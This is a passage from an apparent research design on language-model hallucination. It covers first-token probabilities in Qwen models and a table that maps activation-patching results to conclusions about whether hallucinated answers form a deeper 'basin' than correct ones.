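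The 95% margin is therefore about 6 points, small enough to detect the differences that Akarlar reported. A second model should be larger and instruction-tuned, because a result from one small model may not carry over. Yeom and colleagues found that the wrong first token tends to have a higher probability in such models. They examined cases where the model gave the correct answer substantial probability but the first token did not fit that answer. The chosen token's probability averaged 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in base models of the same sizes.

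The experiment could support Akarlar's claim, refute it or show that a simpler mechanism is at work.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Without a patch, the final answer often differs from the city named first | The run does not commit early |
| Donor states change the outcome no more than the run's own states do | The visible text or the prompt explains the lock-in |
| Both directions shift by the same amount in log-odds, and partial pushes leave a lasting gap | The model accumulates evidence, and wrong answers are not harder to leave |
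| Correction is weaker than corruption, but the patched states do not drift back | Correct answers need more intact components. There is no sign of a basin |
| Small pushes fade in both kinds of run while the runs stay distinct, and large pushes flip the outcome for good | The prompt has two basins |
| The prompt has two basins, and hallucinated runs recover from larger pushes than correct runs do | Hallucination is the deeper basin, as Akarlar proposed |
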